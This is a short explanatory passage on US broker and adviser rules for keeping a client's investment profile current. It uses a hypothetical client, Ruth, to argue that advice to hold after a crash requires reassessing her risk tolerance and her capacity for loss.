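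In the United States, Rule 2111 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to learn a customer's investment profile, which includes risk tolerance, time horizon and financial situation. The rule sets no timetable for updating the profile. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a stricter federal standard, has applied instead to brokers' recommendations to retail customers. A separate record-keeping rule generally requires brokers to send customers their account details, including their investment objectives, at least every 36 months so that customers can correct any errors. Registered investment advisers must update a client's profile as circumstances require.

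A crash can begin and end between two annual reviews, and more easily within 36 months. Ruth's profile could therefore be updated on schedule and still list a preference for 75% in stocks that she no longer has. European and American rules both treat explicit advice to hold an investment as a recommendation, so before the adviser tells her to do nothing, he needs to ask whether her tolerance for risk has changed and check separately whether she can still afford the losses.
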